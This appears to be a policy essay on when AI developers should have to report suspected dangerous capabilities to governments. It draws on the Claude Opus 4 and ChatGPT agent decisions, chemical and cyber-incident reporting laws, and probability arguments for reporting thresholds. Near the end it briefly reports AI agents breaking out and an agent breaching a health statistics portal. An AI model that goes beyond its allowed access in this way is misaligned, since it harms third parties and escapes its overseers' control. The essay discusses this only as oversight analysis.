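| Reasonable belief | The evidence would persuade a qualified person that the model has the capability | Probably not, at 30% |
| Confirmed | A finished trial or laboratory result demonstrates the capability | No |

Statutes rarely attach probabilities to these words, so the boundaries are unclear. A court might decide that a 30% chance that a model could help someone start a pandemic is enough for reasonable belief, the standard in New York's and Illinois's incident laws.

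The "cannot rule out" standard also puts the burden of proof on the developer. It requires a report unless the developer has evidence of safety, whereas the stricter standards require one only if the developer has evidence of danger. A company that does poor testing will therefore have more to report.

### Why a report might come before confirmation

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that confirming whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it. A model far below the threshold may need only a few quick tests, while a model close to it, for which confirmation matters most, may need human trials that last for months.

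Confirming some capabilities would also be too dangerous. No responsible company would make a pandemic virus to test whether its model's instructions work, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that some such tests would be crimes.

In other cases, the government is better placed to do the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 says that the company does not test for nuclear and radiological risks itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, evaluates the models in partnership with Anthropic. To protect nuclear secrets, it gives the company only high-level results and guidance, so Anthropic would struggle to confirm a nuclear capability alone. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone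 would make a biological weapon. Government laboratories and intelligence agencies may be able to check some of those assumptions.

If the law required developers to report a capability only after confirming it, the people best equipped to check it would not learn of it until the developers had finished checking.

### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to a product because of an unconfirmed suspicion about its capabilities. Adding safeguards is different from reporting to a government, but the companies' evidence shows what reports would have been based on under a rule requiring developers to report suspected capabilities.

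Anthropic's decision began with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was far enough below the company's weapons threshold to need no extra protection, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. Anthropic expected its models to be near or past the threshold soon. It decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them, partly to be ready in time and partly because it expected to need practice.

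The stronger protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included separate models that read conversations and block dangerous answers, as well as tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

The results for Claude Opus 4 were mixed. People in the uplift trial wrote much better plans with the model, and it passed the 80% danger threshold on one of two long virology tasks. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte tested it over three days and noted substantially increased risk in parts of the route to a bioweapon. Several outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

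However, Deloitte's specialists saw critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the cut-off of 27 and one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out the danger. Anthropic said its policy required stronger protections for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. The company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

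Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without ASL-3. Sonnet 4 had scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, so those tests had not ruled out the danger for it either. Anthropic ruled it out based on the evidence as a whole, which was probably reasonable because Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the case shows that applying a "cannot rule out" standard still takes judgment, and a company that wanted to avoid a report could judge less honestly.

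A duty to report on reasonable suspicion would have required Anthropic to report Opus 4 by the time Deloitte delivered its findings, if not before. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, so it would not have had to report if the duty required confirmation.

Reasonable belief is harder to judge. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. He could believe this without believing that the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also promised in 2024 to notify the US government about any model that needed more than ASL-2 protections, but it did not know whether Opus 4 needed them, so it was unclear whether the promise applied.

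### ChatGPT agent

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated the product as High even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the High threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but the company reasoned that improvements like these could together bring a model up to the threshold.

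OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT agent were less alarming than Anthropic's. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It had the best score among the models on a harder test about faulty laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert's 42%. OpenAI listed no uplift trial among its biological evaluations.

The more worrying evidence came from outsiders. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found the agent roughly as good as OpenAI's o3 model on most tasks, but better when it could search and combine many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards and rated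 its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Some of the low scores were weak evidence of what the product could do. It apparently changed during part of SecureBio's testing and began giving short, hurried answers, which pulled its scores below o3's. A rule that required consistent results would have delayed reporting until someone repeated those tests.

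OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, recommended treating the launch as High. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in Fortune (2025), said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, OpenAI would have had to report ChatGPT agent, and probably an earlier model too, since it had described its earlier models as on the cusp. A reasonable suspicion standard would probably also have covered ChatGPT agent, mainly because of SecureBio's findings, though a careful lawyer could have argued that no single result showed much. A suspicion trigger should therefore let developers and regulators count evidence from a series of models together. Neither a reasonable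 belief standard nor a confirmation standard would clearly have required a report.

The doubt persisted when OpenAI made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence. In 2026 OpenAI was still "treating" GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High, which leaves unclear whether it had confirmed the capability. If a law had required reports only after confirmation, OpenAI could have released several models to the public before any report was due.

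Companies may not be as candid under a legal duty. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish their doubts, which made them look careful. If a company had to report whenever it wrote "we cannot rule this out", and faced a penalty for reporting late, its lawyers might want to approve any such statement before it was written.

### Substantial risks from chemicals

Opponents of a suspicion trigger can say that suspicion is subjective and that regulators will struggle to prove anyone had it. They can also point out that companies may report everything to protect themselves, as some banks do with suspicious transactions. Older reporting duties provide evidence for the first two objections, and some of the best evidence comes from a law on chemicals.

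Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals to report evidence of serious risks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. The duty applies when a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its products poses a "substantial risk" to health or the environment, which can be before anyone has been hurt.

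EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence before reporting. Preliminary results from an unfinished study can be enough if they reliably link the harmful effect to the chemical. This standard is somewhere between reasonable suspicion and reasonable belief.

EPA asks for less evidence when the harm is worse. If a chemical may cause cancer, birth defects or death, its presence on the market is enough evidence that people are exposed to it. For less serious effects, a company has to report only if there are also signs of significant exposure. An AI law could do the same, so that a developer whose model might help kill thousands of people would have to report it even without evidence that a particular group planned to use it. EPA also tells companies to ignore a chemical's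 economic benefits when deciding whether its risk is substantial. A similar rule would stop a developer from arguing that it need not report a model's weapons knowledge because the model is valuable to medicine.

According to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, the reporting duty has no exemption for small businesses or for research and development. An equivalent rule for AI would cover models that a company uses only internally.

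Companies have found section 8(e) hard to follow. In 1991 EPA offered set penalties, with a ceiling on the total, to companies that would search their own files for information they should already have reported. By 1996, 123 companies had settled. When EPA proposed clearer guidance in 1993, companies and trade groups asked for as many "bright lines" as possible. EHS Daily Advisor (2015), a trade publication, still described confusion over the meaning of "substantial risk" and "actual knowledge", and reported that misunderstandings had led some companies to miss required reports and others to file unnecessary ones.

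EPA has also had trouble enforcing the duty. One of its administrative judges imposed a $2,571,800 penalty on Elementis Chromium for not reporting a 2002 epidemiological study of hexavalent chromium. In March 2015, EPA's appeals board decided that the agency's guidance did not require the company to report the study. The decision came 38 years after the duty took effect, and the National Law Review described it as perhaps the first reported decision to examine liability under section 8(e) at such length.

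The law still brings EPA information that it might not otherwise get. EPA also accepts voluntary "For Your Information" submissions from companies, unions, academics and private citizens. Companies sometimes use these when they are unsure whether their evidence meets the standard. An AI coordinator could offer something similar, so that an unsure developer would not have to choose between filing a formal report and staying silent.

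### How doctors interpret "reasonable suspicion"

US states require doctors and many other professionals to report suspected child abuse. *Reasonable suspicion* (Levi and Brown, 2005) describes an anonymous survey on how doctors interpreted this requirement. The survey went to all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,249 (61%) completed it.

Levi and Brown asked the doctors to imagine that they had examined an injured child and gathered as much information as they could. The doctors then said how likely abuse would have to be before they had a reasonable suspicion:

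| Probability of abuse required | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| 10% to 35% | 35% |
| 40% to 50% | 25% |
| 60% to 70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

Suppose all these doctors saw the same child and agreed that there was a 38% chance of abuse. By their own answers, about a third would have a reasonable suspicion and the rest would not.

The survey also asked how high abuse would have to rank on a list of possible explanations for the injury. Twelve percent of doctors said first or second, 41% said third or fourth, and 47% said fifth to tenth. For 85% of doctors, this answer was inconsistent with the probability they required. An explanation that is more than 50% likely must rank first, yet doctors commonly required a probability of 50% to 60% while accepting fourth or fifth place.

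Experience did not seem to help. Trainees answered much as experienced doctors did, and expertise in child abuse made no notable difference. A later analysis of the same survey, *What Is Reasonable Suspicion of Child Abuse?*, sorted 1,012 doctors' own descriptions of the standard into four themes. These did not correlate with expertise either.

The survey covered one state and a hypothetical case, so real decisions may vary less. AI evaluators might also agree more often because they can see the same test scores. But they have fewer past cases to learn from than doctors do, and no one knows how often a worrying virology result has turned out to matter.

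Levi suggested giving reporters a rough probability. He said in Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases* that this would produce better, though not perfect, agreement. An AI law could require a report once a qualified evaluator thought there was at least a one-in-five chance that a model had a listed capability. The developer in the invented virus test, whose team estimated 30%, would have to report. Evaluators could still skew their estimates, but those who agreed about the evidence would also agree on whether they had to report.

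### Whose suspicion counts

The people who notice a danger usually don't decide what to do about it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested Claude Opus 4 and wrote a report, which a separate team critiqued. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. If only that decision counted as the company's suspicion, the reporting period would start at the end of the process, and managers could delay that start by asking for more tests.

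If any one evaluator's suspicion is enough to trigger a report, false reports can become common. Suppose 20 evaluators test a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of becoming wrongly suspicious. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one becomes suspicious is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring at least two suspicious evaluators would cut the chance of a false report to about 26%, but it would also hold back real warnings when only one person had seen the crucial result or had the expertise to understand it.

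EPA's guidance handles this fairly well. Under it, a company has obtained information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of that information obtains it. Those employees have their own duty to report, but a company can take over that duty by setting up an internal procedure. Under the procedure, the company must tell staff what to submit and to whom, warn them about the penalties, and inform them in writing whether it passed their report to EPA. If it did not, employees have a protected right to go to EPA themselves. The managers in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

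An AI law could adopt most of this. A qualified evaluator's written concern would start the time limit, and the company would then have to decide whether the evidence met the standard. If it decided against reporting, the evaluator could go to the coordinator. A team lead could add a dissenting view but could not stop the concern from reaching the people responsible for reporting.

The law should treat outside testers the same way, because some of the clearest warnings in both 2025 decisions came from them. EPA holds companies responsible for what their employees and agents learn. An AI law should explicitly hold developers responsible for what their contracted evaluators learn, so that a developer could not avoid reporting a worrying finding by leaving it with a consultant.

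There is less reason to legally require everyone to report. Pennsylvania extended mandatory child-abuse reporting to essentially anyone in contact with children. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study comparing states with and without universal duties that casts doubt on whether expanding the duty this way works. An ordinary user who is alarmed by a chatbot's answer should be able to report it, but should not be legally required to.

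### The incentive not to test

A reporting duty triggered by knowledge or suspicion gives developers a reason to avoid learning what their models can do. Imagine two companies with equally dangerous models. One hires virologists, discovers that its model could give a beginner dangerous help, and has to report it. The other runs no biological tests, so it saves money, has nothing to report and may release its model first.

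Gaps in testing can also have innocent causes. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons evaluations of its own because it was prioritizing biology. It relied partly on analysis by British and American government institutes. If those institutes had not done that analysis, a reporting duty based only on what Anthropic knew would have produced little information about chemical weapons.

One remedy is to hold companies responsible for what they should have known. EPA's guidance treats a company as having any information that a "prudent person similarly situated" could reasonably be expected to have. For AI, this standard would cover a developer that left a tester's warning unread, and perhaps one that skipped a test all its competitors ran. A regulator would have to prove, after the fact, what a prudent developer would have done. Published test reports make this easier to prove by showing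 what leading companies do, but practice changes quickly and companies would dispute what counts as standard. Lawmakers would also need to put the standard in the statute, because EPA acknowledges that its guidance is not binding.

A duty to test is easier to enforce. The law could specify which tests developers must run, when they must run them, and the minimum effort they must put into elicitation. An inspector could then see that a result was missing without knowing anything about the model's abilities. A developer could still run a required test badly, and even a good test may miss a capability. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

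A "cannot rule out" standard would discourage developers from skipping tests or running them badly, because they would have to report a capability unless adequate testing put their model below the danger level. A developer that skipped the virology test, for example, would have to file a report about virology. Lawmakers would need to limit the standard to large developers or highly capable models, or the coordinator would receive reports about thousands of harmless models. The standard also works only for listed capabilities, since no one can rule out a danger that no one has thought of. For unlisted capabilities, the law would have to rely on reasonable suspicion.

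## Partial evidence, deadlines and staged reports

When a tester first suspects a dangerous capability, the developer can't say much about it. A reporting law must therefore specify when the deadline starts and how much the developer must know by then. Cybersecurity laws mostly require a short report quickly and the details later. The same approach would suit capability reporting, with some changes.

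### When the clock starts

Suppose that a developer tests a new model for hacking skill in March 2027 and plans to release it on April 6. The evidence arrives in pieces:

- **March 1:** In an automated test, the model takes over a simulated water-treatment controller in one run out of 50. No earlier model had managed this.
- **March 3:** An engineer reads the log and writes to colleagues that there is about a one-in-four chance that the model could do the same to real equipment.
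- **March 9:** With better tools, the model succeeds in 12 runs out of 50. An outside specialist thinks the method would work on real equipment, and the company now reasonably believes that the model has the capability.
- **April 20:** A laboratory repeats the attack on a real controller, which confirms the capability.

If the law allows 72 hours, the due date depends on which of these events starts the clock.

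| The clock starts at | Report due | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|
| First odd result (March 1) | March 4 | 33 days before |
| Written suspicion (March 3) | March 6 | 31 days before |
| Reasonable belief (March 9) | March 12 | 25 days before |
| Confirmation (April 20) | April 23 | 17 days after |

The starting point of the time limit matters more here than its length. A 15-day limit that ran from reasonable belief would make the report due on March 24, which is 30 days earlier than under a 72-hour limit that ran from confirmation.

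Counting the three days from the first odd result gives the earliest report, but it isn't very practical. Nobody read the log until March 3, when two of the days had already passed. Automated tests also produce odd results all the time, many of them from bugs, so the company would have to report every one or guess which ones mattered.

A reasonable-belief trigger has a different weakness, because the developer controls when it forms that belief. If the company had put off the better-equipped test until March 29, its report would have been due on April 1. The International Health Regulations, the treaty rules for reporting outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), address this by also setting a deadline for the investigation. Countries must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and they then have 24 hours to notify WHO.

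The deadline for a first warning should run from the date an engineer records a suspicion in writing, because managers can't postpone that date by rescheduling a test.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A manufacturer must report when it becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. Article 14, copied in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*, divides the report into stages:

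1. **An early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware.** This can be little more than the fact of the exploitation and the countries where the product is available. For an incident, the manufacturer also says whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act.
2. **A fuller notification, within 72 hours of the same moment.** It describes in general terms the flaw and how attackers are using it, what the manufacturer has done and what users can do. The manufacturer also indicates how sensitive it considers the information.
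3. **A final report.** For an exploited flaw, this is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the fuller notification. It covers severity and impact, along with the likely cause of an incident or any known attacker exploiting a flaw.

The national response team that receives the notice can ask for a progress report between stages. A manufacturer that has already supplied the information required at a later stage doesn't have to send it again.

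The act is not entirely clear about when a manufacturer "becomes aware". Guidance from July 2026, which Orrick notes is not binding, says this happens after an initial assessment, when the manufacturer has a "reasonable degree of certainty" (Jones Day, 2026). The information can come from any source, and Addleshaw Goddard points out that a customer complaint or a media report starts the reporting period in the same way as the company's own discovery.

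Proving when a developer became aware of a result may be harder. When the EU's reporting platform opened, it did not record when a manufacturer learned of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so companies have to show this from their own records. An AI law should require developers to log when each alarming result appeared, who read it and when. Otherwise a regulator would have no good way to check a deadline that starts when someone becomes aware of a result.

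An AI law could copy these stages, but it would probably need a lower standard of belief. A reasonable degree of certainty is a high standard for a 24-hour warning, and the engineer's one-in-four estimate would not meet it.

### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in 2022, requires an early report followed by updates. A covered organization must report an incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. The statute also bars CISA from requiring this report any sooner, so CISA could not add a 24-hour warning like Europe's without a change in the law.

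The organization has to include details only "to the extent applicable and available". It must then update the report promptly whenever "substantial new or different information" appears, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

In rules proposed in 2024, CISA accepts that an organization may need some preliminary analysis before it can reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but says this should take "hours, not days", according to Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*. CISA also expects technical experts, not executives, to reach that belief, which makes it harder for a company to gain time by sending a finding up the management chain. A report would be due even if the organization had not confirmed the cause, as the National Law Review notes. The Defense Department requires even less certainty, since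 its rule covers activity that "may have" occurred, according to JD Supra.

Most of this is not yet in force. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and sent it to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still pending on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The final text was not public when it went to review, so the triggers and deadlines may differ from those in the proposal (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, October 2026).

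Neither law would have made the developer in the water example report anything, because no one had attacked a real system.

### What each stage of a capability report should contain

A capability usually takes longer to investigate than a break-in. Testers may need several days to rerun a test with better tools, so a fuller notice after 72 hours would often repeat the early warning. A week seems more realistic. The week should start with the early warning, not when the developer becomes more confident in the finding, so that a company that puts off its tests still has to report on time.

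The final report also needs a different deadline. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on a flaw is due only after a fix is available, but a dangerous capability may never have one. A law could instead require the final report 14 days after a test settles the question or 60 days after the fuller notice, whichever comes first. In the water example, the early warning would be due on March 4, the fuller notice on March 11 and the final report on May 4. Without the laboratory test, the final report would be due on May 10 and would have to say that the question was still open.

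The exact numbers are guesses, and a regulator should adjust them once it has seen some real reports. The contents matter more.

| Item | Early warning | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal name, who can use it, planned release date | Stage of training, related models, security of the weights | Versions that the finding covers |
| Test | Simulated attack on a water-treatment controller | How closely the simulation matches real equipment, and which other tests the developer ran | Laboratory attack on a real controller |
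| Elicitation effort | Standard tools, 50 runs | Better tools, 50 more runs, safeguards off | Everything testers tried, including what didn't help |
| Result | 1 success | 12 successes | What happened in the laboratory |
| Confidence | About 25% | About 60%, with each evaluator's estimate | Confirmed, unlikely or unresolved, with a final estimate |
| Alternative explanations | A bug in the simulator, not yet checked | No bug found, but real controllers may have a safety device that the simulator lacks | Which explanations the laboratory excluded |
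| What would settle the matter | A rerun with better tools | An attack on real equipment, which needs a manufacturer's help | Nothing further, or the tests still needed |

Officials can learn little from one success in 50 unless they know how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, but developers will be tempted to say little about this. The last row shows officials where they can help. Here, a government agency might be able to borrow a controller within days, while the developer would have to negotiate for one.

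Reports from different companies would be easier to compare if they used the same terms. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the standards agency NIST, or an outside body such as the Frontier Model Forum, lead work on a common language for capability reports. In a bulletin of November 2, 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* still listed information sharing as an area for future work, and it was discussing incidents rather than newly discovered capabilities.

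### Counting warning signs

Sometimes no single fact justifies a report but several together do. Health officials have a simple method for such cases in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. For other events that might qualify, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
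- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. If it doesn't have enough information to answer them, it can consult WHO without formally notifying it.

Haustein and colleagues tested how reliably officials use these questions in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They asked the offices responsible for notification in 193 countries to judge ten invented events, and 74% responded. An expert panel independently judged the same events. For the five events that the panel thought countries should report, a median of 82% of the offices agreed. For the other five, the median was only 51%, so about half the offices would have reported events that the experts would not. These offices risked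 nothing by answering yes, whereas a real notification can reduce a country's trade and tourism, so offices may be less willing to report real events.

An AI version could use four questions: whether the capability could cause serious harm, whether the result was unexpected, whether others could soon have the capability, and whether defenders would have to change anything. For the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, the answers to the last three would have been yes. That would have been enough to require a report, even if someone had answered no to the first question because there was no immediate threat.

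But a model that suddenly became very good at chess would also get two yes answers, since the result would be unexpected and rivals could probably match it soon. An AI version should therefore require a yes to the harm question and one other. "Could cause" has to mean plausible harm at a later date, or the cryptographic findings might not qualify.

### Combining uncertain evidence

These questions work best when officials roughly know what has happened. A developer often doesn't know whether a capability is real. It can estimate how likely that is with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but not by counting yes answers.

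Suppose a developer initially estimates a 2% chance that a new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The model then scores unusually well on questions about failed experiments and, separately, a virologist working with it finds its advice good enough to follow. Each of these signals would appear for 50% of models that have the capability and 10% of models that don't, so each is five times as likely if the capability is real.

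The calculation is easiest with odds. A 2% chance is the same as odds of 2 to 98, and each independent signal multiplies the odds by five:

(2 ÷ 98) × 5 × 5 ≈ 0.51

The developer converts the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 0.51 ÷ 1.51 ≈ 34%. Either signal alone would give about 9%. A rule that required a report at a probability of 20% or more would therefore be triggered only by the two signals together.

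This only works if the signals are independent. Suppose instead that the virologist just read the model's answers to the same questions, and that those questions and their correct answers had leaked into its training data. A harmless model that had memorized the answers would both score well and impress the virologist, so the virologist's opinion would add much less to the score.

| What the virologist's opinion adds | It multiplies the odds by | Estimated chance |
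|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 5 | 34% |
| Some new evidence: among models with a high score, it appears for 60% of capable ones and 30% of harmless ones | 2 | 17% |
| Nothing, because it repeats the test score | 1 | 9% |

Only the independent opinion raises the estimate above one in five. A developer should therefore group signals by source before multiplying them, because ten alarming answers from one flawed test may be no stronger evidence than one.

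Tests that find nothing also change the estimate. Suppose the developer puts the probability that the model has the capability at 34%, then runs a third independent test that 80% of capable models and 10% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the odds are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, and the estimate drops to about 10%. If poor elicitation means that only 40% of capable models would pass, the same result lowers the estimate only to about 25%, and a report would still be due. A developer therefore can't easily clear a model with a weak test, provided it is honest about the test's weakness.

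The biggest problem is the starting estimate. No one has a good record of how often new models turn out to have a particular dangerous capability, so the 2% is largely a guess. Starting from 0.5%, the same two independent signals give about 11%, and starting from 5% they give about 57%. A developer that wanted to avoid a report could choose a low starting estimate. The regulator could set the estimate for each listed capability, or at least require developers to show their working so that officials can put in their own number. I wouldn't trust the result to the nearest percentage point, but to calculate it a developer has to say which pieces of evidence it thinks are independent.

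### When evaluators disagree

A law that uses a probability as its reporting threshold has to specify which figure to use when evaluators disagree. Three evaluators might look at the same evidence and put the chance of a dangerous capability at 40%, 15% and 5%. If the threshold is 20%, the average just meets it, the median does not, and the highest estimate easily does.

It seems best to base the early warning on the highest estimate from a qualified evaluator who has examined the evidence. This will produce more false reports, which are tolerable only if an early warning is short and easy to withdraw. The fuller notice should give all three estimates with the reasons for them. An average would hide the most useful information, which is that one expert is alarmed and another is not.

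The evaluators' reasons for disagreeing often suggest what to do next. If the worried evaluator used better tools, the others can repeat the test with those tools. If all three accept the result but disagree about whether a beginner could follow the instructions, they need an outside specialist or a trial with beginners, because more runs of the same test won't help. The developer should send the notice without waiting for them to agree.

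### Correcting or withdrawing a report

CIRCIA's duty to update a report is a good model for corrections because it covers "different" information as well as new information. A developer should have to correct a report that was too reassuring as quickly as one that was too alarming. CIRCIA's end point fits capabilities less well, because an incident ends but a model keeps its abilities for as long as someone has a copy. The duty to update should therefore last at least until the final report and resume if later tests change its findings.

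A developer should be able to withdraw a report if the evidence behind it proves unreliable, for example because the simulator had a bug. Losing one piece of evidence may not be enough to justify withdrawal. If leaked answers explain the high score in the virus example but the virologist worked independently, the estimate falls from 34% to 9%, still well above the original 2%. The developer could reasonably withdraw the report under a one-in-five rule, but it should give the new estimate.

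Adding safeguards or cancelling a release would not be good grounds for withdrawal, since the original finding would still be true. The coordinator should keep the withdrawn report on file with the reason for withdrawal, and send the correction to everyone who received the original. Under CIRCIA, CISA must make a report available to other relevant agencies within 24 hours, so a mistaken report could reach several offices before the developer found the mistake.

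A developer that reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong should face no penalty. A penalty would give developers a reason to wait for confirmation, and early warnings are meant to prevent that delay.

### Leaks and premature conclusions

Early reports carry a security risk because a good description of a dangerous capability may help someone else reproduce it before defenders have had time to prepare. The European Commission acknowledges a similar risk in a regulation that supplements the Cyber Resilience Act. It states that, in rare cases, a notification could contain enough information for people with limited skills to build a working exploit without further research.

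According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the national team that receives a notification normally shares it without delay with its counterparts in other affected countries, but can hold it back in exceptional circumstances on justified cybersecurity grounds. Pistillo and Stix would restrict access further for AI by letting governments classify the most sensitive reports.

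The simplest safeguard is to leave the dangerous material out of the report. A developer can give early warning that a model may be able to attack water-treatment controllers, but omit the attack itself. Officials who need the details could read them at the developer's office or on a classified system. CIRCIA requires CISA to protect reports at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems. That standard may be adequate for reports of most break-ins, but it seems too weak for instructions on growing a virus.

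Companies also worry about what a government will do with an early admission. CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom-of-information laws, preserves legal privilege and trade-secret protection for companies that file them, and bars courts from admitting them as evidence. Governments generally can't use information obtained solely from a report to regulate the company that filed it. But if a company doesn't report and CISA has to subpoena it, CISA can pass what it learns to regulators and prosecutors, so companies do better by reporting on time.

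An AI law should copy most of this, but completely barring regulators from using the reports would go too far. Several bills in Congress propose giving a regulator the power to block a dangerous model, and under such a ban the regulator might be unable to act on the report that revealed the danger. The law could instead protect companies from penalties and lawsuits for filing a report, while allowing officials to use its contents to prevent harm.

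Another objection is that people may come to treat a tentative report as a conclusion. Officials who read in March that there is a 25% chance a model has a capability may treat it as established by June, especially if several agencies have repeated the claim without the number. The developer may also become reluctant to contradict its own report. Requiring reports to include alternative explanations from the first day should help, as should having someone who did not write the early warning review the final report.

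The coordinator could also put an expiry date on each early warning, after which agencies would have to check for an update before relying on it. Expiry should never count as clearance, because a developer could then clear a warning by doing no further tests.

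## Missed warnings and floods of false alarms

A law that requires early warnings based on partial evidence will produce some reports about harmless models. Requiring stronger evidence will reduce these false alarms, but it will also leave a larger number of dangerous capabilities unreported. The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many reports the coordinator can read.

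### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a way of analyzing decisions made on uncertain evidence. It grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. A developer with a worrying test result faces a similar choice, with four possible outcomes.

| | Developer reports | Developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The capability is dangerous** | Hit | Miss (a missed warning) |
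| **The capability is harmless** | False alarm | Correct silence |

If developers scored every finding from 0 to 100 for how alarming it looked, harmless findings might average 40 and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. The two groups would overlap, so no cut-off would separate them perfectly.

| Test | Report at or above | Dangerous findings missed | Harmless findings reported |
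|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary | 50 | 16% | 16% |
| Ordinary | 55 | 31% | 7% |
| More precise | 50 | 2% | 2% |

Moving the cut-off on the ordinary test reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The more precise test halves the spread of the scores, so the groups overlap less and both mistakes become rarer. Better elicitation and larger trials can also reduce the spread in real evaluations, so it makes sense to spend money on testing before arguing about small changes to the cut-off.

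Officials will notice false alarms much more easily than missed warnings, because someone who loses a week to a false alarm will complain, while a missed warning may come to light only when somebody uses the capability. Even incidents that leave traces in other people's computers can stay hidden. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

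A warning can also reach a government but not the people who can act on it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian health statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An office that adjusts its reporting trigger in response to complaints will tend to make it too strict, because people can't complain about warnings they don't know they missed.

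### The break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how likely a danger has to be before a report is worth making. Let p be the probability that the capability is dangerous, c the cost of a false alarm and b the net benefit of a true warning. Staying silent counts as zero. The expected value of a report is then:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. Rearranging gives the break-even rule, which is to report when:

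p > c ÷ (c + b)

Suppose a false alarm costs $50,000, mostly in staff time, and a true warning is worth $50 million because it cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points. On these figures, a developer should report a capability if the chance that it is dangerous is at least 50,000 ÷ 50,050,000, or about one in 1,000.

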